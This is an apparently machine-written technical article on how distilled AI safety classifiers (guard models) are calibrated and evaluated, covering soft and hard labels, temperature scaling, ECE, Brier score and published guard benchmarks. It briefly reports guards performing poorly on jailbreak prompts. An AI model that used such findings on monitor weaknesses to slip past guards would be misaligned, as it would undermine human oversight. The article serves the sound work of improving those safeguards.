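# Calibration of safety classifiers trained on soft labels from teacher models

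## Soft labels, hard labels and what a calibrated probability is

A safety classifier scores text or images, such as a user's message or another model's answer, for harm or breach of a policy. The score is a number between 0 and 1 that operators read as the probability that the item is harmful. Depending on the score, a moderation system blocks the item, lets it through or sends it to a person. A classifier that checks another model's inputs or outputs is called a guard model, and most guard models are language models with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network).

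That size is a problem because the guard has to run alongside the model it protects. Current phones have 6 to 12 gigabytes of memory, and an app can use only a small part of it, so a guard with 7 billion parameters does not fit (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024, *HarmAug*). Developers also have to call the guard repeatedly when they test their own models for weaknesses before release. The usual remedy is distillation, in which engineers train a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. Lee and colleagues trained a student with 435 million parameters from Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion. On the same test messages, the student needed 25% of the teacher's time per token, 12% of its peak memory and 26% of its monetary cost.

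A training set can record a teacher model's judgment of a message as a hard label, which is a target of exactly 0 or 1, or as a soft label, which is a probability in between. It is not obvious that training on soft labels gives the student trustworthy probabilities, though they seem the natural choice for that purpose.

### The loss and where it is smallest

Training adjusts the student so as to shrink a loss, a number that measures how far its scores lie from the targets. For yes-or-no questions the standard choice is the cross-entropy. With a target p and a student score s, it is

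L(s) = −p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s).

Its slope is

dL/ds = −p/s + (1 − p)/(1 − s) = (s − p) / (s(1 − s)).

The denominator is always positive, so the loss falls while s is below p, rises once s is above p, and has its minimum at s = p. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) works with the logit, the network's raw score before a final function converts it to a probability. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit is s − p. Lee and colleagues write the soft part of their loss as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which differs from the cross-entropy only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student, so the minimum is still at s = p.

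In practice, a student model cannot distinguish between all messages. It gives the same score to messages it cannot tell apart, and the loss on that group is lowest when the score equals the average of their targets.

### Observed, cut and drawn labels

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners give off dangerous fumes when mixed. The question could come from a worried parent or from someone who intends harm, and the teacher gives the message a 0.7 probability of being harmful. That probability is the soft label, and the student's loss is smallest when its score is also 0.7. A hard label for the same message can be produced in several ways, which lead to quite different students.

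An observed label comes from outside the teacher. A person judges the message, or a real outcome settles the matter, and the teacher's 0.7 plays no part. If a share q of messages like this one are harmful, the labels average q over many such messages, and the student's best score is q, however far that lies from 0.7. (A single rater's judgment is of course only one opinion, and raters disagree.)

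A cut label is the teacher's probability rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5, so 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all become 1. For a label of 1, the loss is −log s, where s is the student's probability. This loss keeps falling as s approaches 1, so training pushes the logit upwards without limit. Lee and colleagues labelled their machine-written training messages this way. In a group of messages that the student cannot tell apart, the average cut label is the share of messages that the teacher scores above 0.5. A student trained on these labels therefore estimates how often the teacher would flag such messages, which can be far from how often they are harmful. If the teacher gives every message in the group 0.7, it implies that three in ten are harmless, but every cut label is 1.

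A drawn label is chosen at random and is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. Averaged over draws, the loss equals the soft-label loss, so the best score is again 0.7. Sampling adds noise, however. A single draw has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, or a standard deviation of about 0.46, and the student has to average this noise out over many examples. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025), a paper on distilling language models, includes a similar toy experiment that compares a student trained on the teacher's full probabilities with one trained on 50 random draws. At a probability of 0.7, the average of 50 draws has a variance of 0.0042.

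| Target for the message | Value recorded | Score with the lowest average loss | Variance per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Drawn label | 1 or 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Cut label | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Observed label | 1 or 0 | q, the true frequency | q(1 − q) |

A claim that soft labels beat hard ones means little unless we know how the hard labels were produced. If they were sampled from the teacher's probabilities, the comparison measures only the effect of sampling noise. If they were made by applying a threshold to those probabilities, it measures the effect of the information lost by rounding. Only a comparison with observed labels can show whether the teacher's probabilities were right.

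### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is calibrated when its scores match frequencies: of the items it scores at 0.7, 70% turn out to be harmful, and so on for every other score. In symbols,

P(harmful | score = v) = v for every v between 0 and 1.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates calibration with 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The paper defines calibration in terms of the model's confidence in whichever class it picks. A moderation system needs calibrated probabilities for the harmful class, including at low scores, so one in ten items scored 0.1 should be harmful.

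A single message cannot show whether a classifier is calibrated. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) stresses in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that calibration is defined only over a dataset, because it depends on observed frequencies, and that a model calibrated on one dataset may not be calibrated on another. He also describes a degenerate case. If 2% of a platform's messages are harmful, a classifier that returns 0.02 for every message is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling harmful messages from harmless ones.

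That classifier lacks ranking quality, the ability to score harmful items above harmless ones. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score, so that 0.7 becomes 0.49 and 0.2 becomes 0.04, leaves AUC unchanged but destroys any calibration the classifier had. Even a classifier that ranks perfectly can be badly calibrated. If every harmful item scores 0.51 and every harmless one 0.49, AUC is 1, but every score is off by 0.49. A high AUC for a distilled guard model is therefore no evidence that its probabilities are calibrated.

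Engineers also use "calibrated" in a different sense, for a threshold set to produce a chosen flag rate, such as flagging 1% of harmless traffic. Setting such a threshold requires good ranking and a sample of traffic, and it works equally well on scores that can't be read as probabilities. A threshold of 0.93 therefore doesn't imply that 93% of the items at that score are harmful.

### Temperature and its two uses

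Temperature is a number T that divides the logits before they become probabilities. For a yes-or-no classifier with logit z, the score becomes

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

The message about cleaners, at 0.7, has a logit of about 0.85. Its score falls to 0.60 at T = 2 and rises to 0.84 at T = 0.5. Every score moves towards 0.5 as T grows, and towards 0 or 1 as T approaches zero. The limit at zero is the cut label again, so Lee and colleagues treat a teacher temperature of 0 as hard labelling. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising the probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the same result without the logits, which helps when a teacher's provider reveals only probabilities.

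Hinton and colleagues use temperature before and during training. They raise T until the teacher's targets are suitably soft, because a confident teacher produces targets so close to 0 and 1 that the differences between them barely affect the loss. They train the student at the same high temperature and then set T back to 1, which matters for calibration. A student that matches the teacher at T = 2 has learned the teacher's logits, so at T = 1 it returns 0.7 for the message about cleaners. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) finds a statistical justification for applying the temperature only to the teacher. The student then returns 0.60 for the same message, which is an improvement if the teacher was overconfident but otherwise introduces an error.

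When correct labels are available, Hinton and colleagues add a second loss term for them, usually with a much lower weight. This shifts the training target. For example, at T = 1 and with equal weights, a soft label of 0.7 and an observed label of 1 have the same effect as a single target of 0.85.

Guo and colleagues use temperature scaling, the simplest form of recalibration, on a model that has finished training. They leave the network unchanged and choose the temperature T that minimizes cross-entropy on labelled examples it was not trained on. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this cut a 110-layer network's expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 16.53% to 1.26%. The model still chooses the same classes, so its accuracy does not change.

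Temperature scaling cannot shift all scores in the same direction, a limitation that matters more for safety classifiers than for photo recognition. It leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and moves the others towards or away from 0.5. A classifier whose scores are all too high, perhaps because harmful items were far more common in its training data than in live traffic, needs a downward shift. Platt scaling can provide this because it fits an offset as well as a multiplier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling for two classes as Platt scaling with the offset fixed at zero. Temperature scaling can also go wrong when fitted on a small sample. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the examples used for fitting, the best temperature is zero, which drives every score to an extreme. They suggest forbidding temperatures below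 1 in that situation.

### The case for soft labels, and the doubt

One argument for soft labels is that they carry more information than hard labels. Hinton and colleagues observe that an image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot, and that such ratios show how the teacher generalises. A yes-or-no safety classifier has only one wrong answer per item, so its soft labels carry less of this information. Each label is a single number for how close the item lies to the boundary between the two classes, which is still the number a moderation system most needs for difficult cases.

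The other part is about variance. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) proves that if an ideal teacher's soft labels are the true probabilities, the student's loss varies less from one training sample to the next than it would with hard labels drawn from those probabilities (the 0.21 in the example above is this effect for one message). In a simulation where the true probabilities were known, students trained on them were clearly more accurate than students trained on hard labels when there were few examples, and the advantage narrowed as the number of examples grew. The simulation measured accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence that soft labels improve calibration.

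A more direct argument for calibration is that soft labels discourage overconfidence. Guo and colleagues note that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its loss further by becoming more confident, and they link overconfidence to this. With a soft label of 0.7, by contrast, the loss rises if the prediction goes above 0.7. Valdenegro-Toro also argues that soft labels reduce overconfidence, but his come from a fixed smoothing formula or from several human annotators. A teacher model is usually a large network that itself learned from hard labels, so it may well be overconfident in the way Guo and colleagues describe.

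A teacher's soft label of 0.7 may be wrong, and the loss pulls the student towards it either way. Menon and colleagues derive a bound for imperfect teachers that includes a term for the teacher's error, and more training examples do not shrink that term. A more accurate teacher does not necessarily help either. In one of their simulations, all the teachers were equally accurate but some had distorted probabilities, and the best student came from the teacher with undistorted ones.

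If 60% of messages like the one about cleaners are harmful, the teacher's estimate of 0.7 is off by 0.1, a squared error of 0.01, however many messages it labels. The average of n observed labels is unbiased but has a variance of 0.24/n, which falls below 0.01 when n exceeds 24. The average is therefore the better estimate once there are more than 24 observed labels on comparable messages. The teacher's estimate is better when there are fewer, which may be the case for rare kinds of harm.

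A student can be poorly calibrated even when its teacher is well calibrated. Hinton and colleagues note that a small model typically cannot match the soft targets exactly, and nothing in the loss ensures that the remaining errors cancel out at each score. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, plots the calibration of a large teacher beside that of its small student to illustrate that distillation does not necessarily preserve calibration.

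## How calibration is measured

To find out whether a student's scores are calibrated, an evaluator needs many test messages whose labels are known.

### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

The evaluator groups test messages with similar scores into bins, then computes each bin's mean score and share of harmful messages. A reliability diagram plots the share against the mean score. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high.

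Suppose a test set of 1,000 messages falls into three groups:

| Messages | Mean score | Harmful messages | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.02 | 9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 18 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

All three points lie below the diagonal, so this classifier overstates harm everywhere. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many items each point represents. Here, the plot would not show that the leftmost point covers nine tenths of the messages.

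The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the size of its group:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |s̄_b − ȳ_b|

where n_b is the number of messages in group b, s̄_b their mean score and ȳ_b the share that are harmful. In the example this gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.06 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.031.

The error is only three percentage points because most of the test messages are easy to classify and have a gap of just 0.01. Among the 100 messages scored 0.50 or 0.95, where a system might block the message or refer it to a person, the average gap is 0.22. The ECE therefore depends on the mix of messages in the test set as well as on the classifier. Adding 9,000 more easy messages with the same gap of 0.01 would lower it to 0.012. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group (0.25 here). Adding easy messages does not lower this measure, but it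 can be high by chance when a group contains only a few messages.

The useless constant forecast described earlier would have an ECE of zero here if it scored every message 0.055, since 55 of the 1,000 messages are harmful. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on recalibration, makes the same objection to ECE. Less obviously, a guard can also have a low ECE when its scores pile up at the extremes. If a guard returns only 0 or 1 and is right on 97% of messages, its ECE is 0.03, about the same as in the example, but its operator can't change its decisions by moving the threshold between 0 and 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of scientific question answering, always shows calibration plots beside the ECE for this reason.

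ECE also doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. The mean score minus the base rate shows the overall direction, and here the scores are too high by 0.086 − 0.055 = 0.031 on average. *V-ECE* (2026) splits the error into an overconfident and an underconfident part, but a score that overstates harm can count as underconfident. For example, the 900 easy messages score 0.02 when 1% of them are harmful, which overstates harm. The classifier is 98% confident that they are harmless and right 99% of the time, so in the paper's terms it is underconfident.

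### Choices that change the number

Two evaluators can compute quite different ECEs from the same scores, partly because one may use the harm probability and the other the confidence in whichever class the model picks. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) makes this distinction in its definitions. A message scored 0.02 for harm has a confidence of 0.98. When ECE is computed from confidence with ten equal-width groups, the 900 easy messages (confidence 0.98) and the 40 high-scoring ones (confidence 0.95) fall in the same group. That group's mean confidence is 0.979 and its accuracy is 0.978, so the gap almost vanishes because slight underconfidence about harmless messages offsets serious overconfidence about harmful ones. The ECE falls from 0.031 with harm probabilities to 0.013 with confidence.

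Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) use the confidence version in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, as do Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) in *Safety Reconstructed*, which introduces a new guard model. Their figures are useful for comparing guards, but a low value does not show that the harm score itself is calibrated.

Measured calibration also depends on how the scores are grouped. Equal-width groups divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same length. When harm is rare, the lowest interval holds nearly all the messages and the others hold very few. Equal-count groups avoid this imbalance but can put all the messages near a decision threshold into one group. Ten groups of 100 would merge the 60 messages at 0.50 with the 40 at 0.95, giving a mean score of 0.68 and a harmful share of 0.46. The gap of 0.22 remains only because both sets of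 scores err in the same direction.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain et al., 2020) compared ways of grouping scores on simulated classifiers with known calibration error. Equal-count groups gave less biased estimates than equal-width ones. The paper also used calibration error estimates to choose a recalibration method for each of ten image networks. The usual ECE, with 15 equal-width groups, agreed with the paper's best estimate of the right choice in three cases. A variant that uses equal-count groups, and adds groups for as long as the observed rate keeps rising with the score, agreed in seven.

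The number of groups can bias the measured error in either direction. Errors of opposite sign cancel within a wide group, and Chatterjee and Barber (2026) note in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that with unlimited data, grouping can only understate the error. With limited data, noise pushes the measured error up, because the observed share in a small group rarely equals the true rate and absolute gaps cannot cancel between groups. A perfectly calibrated classifier with the scores in the example would have an average ECE of about 0.0075 with 1,000 test messages and about 0.023 with 100. An ECE of 0.031 is therefore clear evidence of miscalibration with 1,000 messages but weak evidence with 100.

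For a squared version of ECE, Chatterjee and Barber show that this bias is at most the number of groups divided by the number of messages, and the bound is tight up to a constant. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive a best number of groups that grows with the cube root of the number of messages, so eight times as many messages support only twice as many groups. Chatterjee and Barber also restate a proof that, without assumptions about the data, any estimate of this error can be badly wrong however large the sample.

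Coarse scores add calibration error. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) used a commercial classifier to code police crash reports. It returned probabilities to two decimal places, and never returned zero in 2.4 million answers. If the lowest possible score is 0.01 and only 0.4% of items are positive, the mean score exceeds the base rate by at least 0.006, so the ECE is at least 0.006 however well the classifier ranks items. One advantage of coarse scores is that the evaluator can group items by exact score instead of choosing bins.

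### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score needs no groups. With a score s_i and an outcome y_i of 0 or 1 for each message,

Brier = (1/n) · Σ_i (s_i − y_i)².

If every message in the example has exactly its group's mean score, the Brier score is 0.0349. The constant forecast of 0.055 gets 0.0520, so the Brier score puts the two in the right order where ECE reverses them. A decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, which Rafe and Das use, explains why:

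Brier = Σ_b (n_b/n)(s̄_b − ȳ_b)² − Σ_b (n_b/n)(ȳ_b − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

where ȳ is the base rate. The first term measures calibration and is a squared relative of ECE. The second, called resolution, measures how far the groups differ from the base rate in how often they are harmful, and it lowers the score. The last is the uncertainty in the data, which no classifier can change. (The split is exact only when all scores within a group are equal.)

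| | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier in the example | 0.0050 | 0.0221 | 0.0520 | 0.0349 |
| Constant score of 0.055 | 0 | 0 | 0.0520 | 0.0520 |

The split also shows that perfectly recalibrating the three scores would lower the Brier score only to 0.0299. Lowering it further would require a classifier that separates the messages better.

Without decomposing the Brier score, one cannot distinguish poor calibration from poor resolution. Lek and colleagues present the Brier score and the log loss as calibration measures, but a guard can improve on both just by separating safe from unsafe messages more sharply. Brier scores also look small when harm is rare. A classifier that always returns 0 scores 0.055 here, so a Brier score means little without comparing it to the uncertainty term.

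The calibration term still depends on the choice of groups. Chatterjee and Barber propose an estimate that doesn't use groups. They sort the items by score, multiply each item's error (outcome minus score) by the error of the next item in the list, and divide the sum of the products by the number of items. In a calibrated classifier, neighbouring errors are unrelated and the products average about zero. If scores near 0.95 are too high, the errors there are negative on average, which makes the average product positive. On four sentiment classifiers applied to Amazon reviews, this estimate followed the reference value more reliably than the grouped estimates did, though the reference was itself a bias-corrected grouped estimate from 50,000 reviews.

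Log loss is the cross-entropy from training, averaged over the test messages with their outcomes as targets. It is 0.132 for the example and 0.213 for the constant forecast. More than half of the 0.132 comes from 21 messages, the nine harmful ones scored 0.02 and the twelve harmless ones scored 0.95. A harmless message scored 0.9999 adds 9.2 to the sum, but at most 1 in the Brier score. Log loss is therefore good at exposing rare, confident errors, but a few wrong test labels can dominate it. It is infinite if a harmful message is scored 0, so the evaluator has to set a minimum score. The penalty for such a message then depends on that minimum, and is 6.9 at 0.001 and 13.8 at 0.000001.

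### Slope, intercept and confident errors

The calibration slope and intercept, which come from medical statistics, describe the shape of the error. The evaluator fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the logits of the scores:

P(harmful | s) = σ(a + b · logit(s)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A calibrated classifier has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. When the slope is near 1, a negative intercept means the scores are too high throughout their range. The example gives a ≈ −1.23 and b ≈ 0.81, so its scores are too high and somewhat too extreme. Correcting both problems requires Platt scaling.

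A slope and an intercept can only describe errors that follow a straight line in the logits. The fitted curve gives a harmful share of 0.23 for messages scored 0.50, where the observed share is 0.30, and 0.76 for messages scored 0.95, where the observed share is 0.70. The slope can also vary between questions put to the same model. Rafe and Das compared the model's scores with the coded fields of police reports and found slopes from 0.51 to 1.24 across nine crash variables. A classifier that scores several kinds of harm probably needs a separate calibration check for each.

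Lek and colleagues also measure overconfident errors, the wrong decisions a model makes with more than 90% confidence, as a share of all test examples. Dividing by the number of errors instead would usually give a far larger figure. In the worked example, 21 of 1,000 messages are overconfident errors, or 2.1%.

The measure is a poor test of calibration, although it is easy to explain and directly relevant to errors a guard might make without anyone noticing. If the scores in the example were perfectly calibrated, the expected number of errors would be 18 among the 900 messages scored 0.02 and two among the 40 scored 0.95. That total of 20 overconfident errors is close to the 21 observed. But the classifier missed half as many harmful messages as its scores implied and wrongly flagged six times as many harmless ones, and these differences nearly cancel in the total. A model whose confidence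 never exceeds 90% also gets the best possible result, zero, regardless of its other errors.

### When the test labels are probabilities

All these measures assume that each test message has a yes-or-no label. An evaluator of a distilled classifier may have only the teacher's soft labels. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, argues that ordinary ECE then asks the wrong question. If a radiologist is 70% confident that a scan shows a malignant tumour, Leznik treats the 70% as the complete answer given the evidence, and the biopsy result as the answer to a different question. On this view, turning a soft label into 0 or 1 before testing throws away the very thing the model had to learn. His remedy is to replace the share of harmful messages in each group with the mean soft label t̄_b:

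SMECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |s̄_b − t̄_b|

SMECE is the same as ordinary ECE when all the labels are 0 or 1. For example, a student might score a group of four messages 0.62, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74, while the teacher labels them 0.55, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.70. The mean score is 0.68 and the mean label is 0.65, so the SMECE is 0.03. Rounding the teacher's labels at 0.5 would make all four equal to 1, and the ECE would be 0.32.

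Leznik's evidence is a simulation in which the true probabilities are known. A model that returns exactly those probabilities has a SMECE of zero, but its ECE stays at about 0.115 whether the test set has 500 items or 10,000. A model with exaggerated probabilities gets a better ECE, about 0.04. Leznik made the yes-or-no labels by cutting the true probabilities at 0.5, and the result depends on this choice. He concedes that if the labels are drawn at random from the true probabilities, the ECE of the correct model tends to zero as the sample grows.

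The paper's case against cut labels is sound, but it doesn't extend to real or randomly drawn outcomes, because ECE averages the labels in a group before comparing them with the scores. Over 1,000 items whose correct score is 0.51, the drawn labels average close to 0.51. A model that scores these items 0.51 then has an ECE near zero, and one that scores them 0.99 has an ECE of about 0.48. Elsewhere the paper wrongly claims that, with drawn labels, ECE would count an error of about 0.5 on each item correctly scored 0.51 and would be lower for a score of 0.99.

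Test labels that record only the majority vote can worsen calibration when engineers also use them to recalibrate a classifier. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial dataset in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one cluster of items, so the majority label there was always the same. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels reduced the ECE against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against labels drawn from the annotators' actual split from 6.26% to 9.64%.

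SMECE shares a weakness with ECE, which is that errors cancel within a group. The student in the example missed individual labels by as much as 0.10 and still got 0.03. The soft-label Brier score compares message by message:

Soft-label Brier = (1/n) · Σ_i (s_i − t_i)²

which is about 0.006 for the four messages. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) sums the squared differences over all classes. With two classes that doubles the number, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

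If outcomes really do occur with probability t, the ordinary Brier score is on average the soft-label score plus a constant:

E[(s − y)²] = (s − t)² + t(1 − t).

The last term does not depend on the classifier. Drawn outcomes therefore favour the same classifier as correct soft labels do, but they are noisier, so an evaluator needs more of them. Soft labels from a few raters also carry some of this noise. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying comments with five labels each, notes that even a model that correctly predicted the split among all possible raters could not exactly match five sampled labels. If 70% of possible raters would call a comment harmful, the share among five of them has a variance of 0.21/5 = 0.042, so a perfect model's soft-label Brier score cannot average less than that.

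The choice of test label can reverse a comparison between two models. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs that 100 people had each labelled. The model trained on majority labels had a lower ECE than the one trained on soft labels when measured against the majority vote (0.036 against 0.098), but a higher ECE when measured against the full spread of answers (0.090 against 0.031). Kohli also applied Murphy's split to the soft-label Brier score. Training on soft labels cut the calibration term from 0.033 to 0.005 and raised resolution from 0.160 to 0.171, so most of the gain was in calibration.

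### Agreement with the teacher and agreement with the truth

Kohli's soft labels record what people answered, whereas a teacher model's soft labels are predictions that can be wrong. Leznik treats the two alike, writing that SMECE is the appropriate measure for a distilled student and that measuring calibration against hard test labels is less relevant. This holds for an engineer who wants to know whether the student has copied its teacher, but not for a moderation system, which uses the score to estimate how often such messages are harmful.

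Take 100 messages like the earlier question about household cleaners. The teacher gives each one 0.70, and 60 of them are in fact harmful. Three students score all of them at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.95. Their calibration errors depend on the test labels:

| Test labels | Mean label | Student at 0.60 | Student at 0.70 | Student at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's soft labels (SMECE) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
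| Labels drawn from the teacher's probabilities | about 0.70 | about 0.10 | about 0 | about 0.25 |
| Teacher's labels cut at 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Observed labels | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Any of the three students can appear best calibrated, depending on the labels used to measure calibration. The student that most exaggerates the harm does best against cut labels, and the one that copies the teacher's mistake does best against the teacher's soft labels. The student whose scores match how often the messages are harmful does best only against the observed labels.

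The two kinds of agreement are related. In any group of messages, the student's gap from the truth is at most its gap from the teacher plus the teacher's own gap from the truth:

|s̄_b − ȳ_b| ≤ |s̄_b − t̄_b| + |t̄_b − ȳ_b|.

A low SMECE means the first part is small, but it doesn't measure the second. Measuring both parts on the same messages shows whether miscalibration comes from the teacher or the training. If the student's scores are close to the teacher's but far from the observed labels, the problem is the teacher. Training is the problem if the student's scores are far from those of a well-calibrated teacher.

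Observed labels also contain errors. Rafe and Das show that when the reference labels miss some true cases but include no false ones, the observed shares shrink by the fraction missed. If reviewers overlook a fifth of harmful messages, a group that is 70% harmful appears to be 56% harmful, and a correct score of 0.70 looks 0.14 too high. When competent people disagree about a message, there may be no single right label, and the share of people who would call it harmful is one candidate for the truth.

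## Guard models tested for calibration, 2024 to 2026

Guard models are the usual teachers for small safety classifiers, and their calibration is the baseline a distilled student has to beat. Liu and colleagues published the first broad test of guard calibration in October 2024 and presented it at ICLR in 2025. They tested nine open guards on 12 public datasets. Six of the guards judge both prompts and responses: three generations of Meta's Llama Guard, two versions of Nvidia's Aegis Guard, and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. The other three, including MD-Judge from the Shanghai AI Lab, judge only responses.

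### The first broad test

A guard of this kind is a language model that answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before it produces the word, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues keep only the logits of the two verdict tokens and rescale them:

P(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

Logits of 2 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe" give a probability of 0.73 for "unsafe". The study excludes commercial moderation services because their scores cannot easily be interpreted as probabilities.

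WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues treat an ECE above 10% as poor. WildGuard's ECE varied widely across prompt datasets, from 4.4% to 33.8%. On one set of test prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, far more often than their accuracy justified.

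Two of the seven prompt datasets contain only harmful prompts, which makes the averages hard to interpret. A guard that labels every prompt unsafe with full confidence has an ECE of zero on such a set. Without those two datasets, WildGuard's average ECE rises to 18.1%, and the permissive version of Aegis Guard then has the lowest average, at 15.5%.

The guards did much worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts rewritten to slip past a model's safeguards. On these prompts their ECE ranged from 34.9% to 69.3%, against 12.1% to 30.8% on the responses. WildGuard had the 34.9%, alongside an F1 of 92.8%. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful items that the guard flags.)

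Overconfidence can explain only part of the 34.9% ECE. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of verdicts were wrong, whatever the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, because confidence can't exceed 100%. If the ECE follows the paper's own definition, at least 21 points must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied, and softening the scores would make that part worse.

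Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the responses. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on answers from Qwen and 37.3% on answers from Koala, though both chatbots had received the same kinds of attack. Each subset has only 33 to 69 responses, spread over 15 score bins, so some of the variation is probably noise.

### Temperature scaling and contextual calibration

Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each guard on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful prompts, and applied it to every other dataset. This lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine guards, usually by one to three points. The average for MD-Judge, the best calibrated guard, rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The averages on prompts hardly changed, except for the first Llama Guard.

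The improvement depends on the data used to fit the temperature. The XSTest temperature lowered Llama Guard 3's ECE on test prompts from WildGuardMix, WildGuard's own dataset, only from 20.5% to 20.4%, while a temperature fitted on 100 examples from that dataset's training data lowered it to 16.4%. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports larger gains for six general-purpose language models, which engineers also use as teachers. Fitting one temperature per model on half of a pool of messages cut ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The ECE of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 16.9% to 3.7%.

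Temperature scaling cannot remove all of the remaining error. On the WildGuardMix prompts, the first Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged only 2.4% of the harmless ones. Given the dataset's mix of harmful and harmless prompts, its "unsafe" verdicts were right about 93% of the time and its "safe" verdicts about 67%. Its confidence should be much lower for "safe" verdicts and almost unchanged for "unsafe" ones, but a single temperature lowers both.

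Contextual calibration can move scores in one direction, and it needs no labelled examples. It comes from earlier work on prompting language models and has three steps:

1. The engineer gives the guard its usual instructions with a message that has no content, such as a single space, and reads off the two probabilities. Llama Guard 3 gives 0.905 for "safe" and 0.095 for "unsafe".
2. For each real message, the engineer divides the guard's two probabilities by the corresponding values for the blank one. A message at 0.70 safe and 0.30 unsafe becomes 0.77 and 3.16.
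3. Rescaling the two numbers to add up to 1 gives the new score, here 0.80 for "unsafe".

This amounts to adding a constant to every logit, which is log(0.905/0.095) = 2.25 in the example. Platt scaling also adds a constant, but fits it to labelled data instead of setting it from a blank message. Unlike temperature scaling, this correction changes decisions, because the guard now flags every message that originally scored above 0.095.

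The method assumes that a message without content should get a 50% probability of being harmful. This is a strange assumption for a safety classifier, because a blank message is harmless and should be classified as safe. WildGuard gives it a 99.5% probability of being safe, so after the correction WildGuard flags any message that originally got more than a 0.5% probability of being harmful. Its ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on one of the all-harmful datasets but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI Moderation, which contains mostly safe prompts.

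Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration is the better method for prompts, since it lowered the average ECE of every guard except WildGuard. Much of that gain comes from the two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, where any shift towards "unsafe" looks like an improvement. The table gives average ECE on prompts in percent, with the last two columns recalculated for the five datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts.

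| Guard | Original, all seven | Temperature scaling, all seven | Contextual calibration, all seven | Original, five mixed | Contextual calibration, five mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 19.7 | 17.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 20.7 | 22.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 19.2 | 19.9 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 19.7 | 15.2 |
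| Aegis Guard, permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 15.5 | 15.7 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 33.7 |

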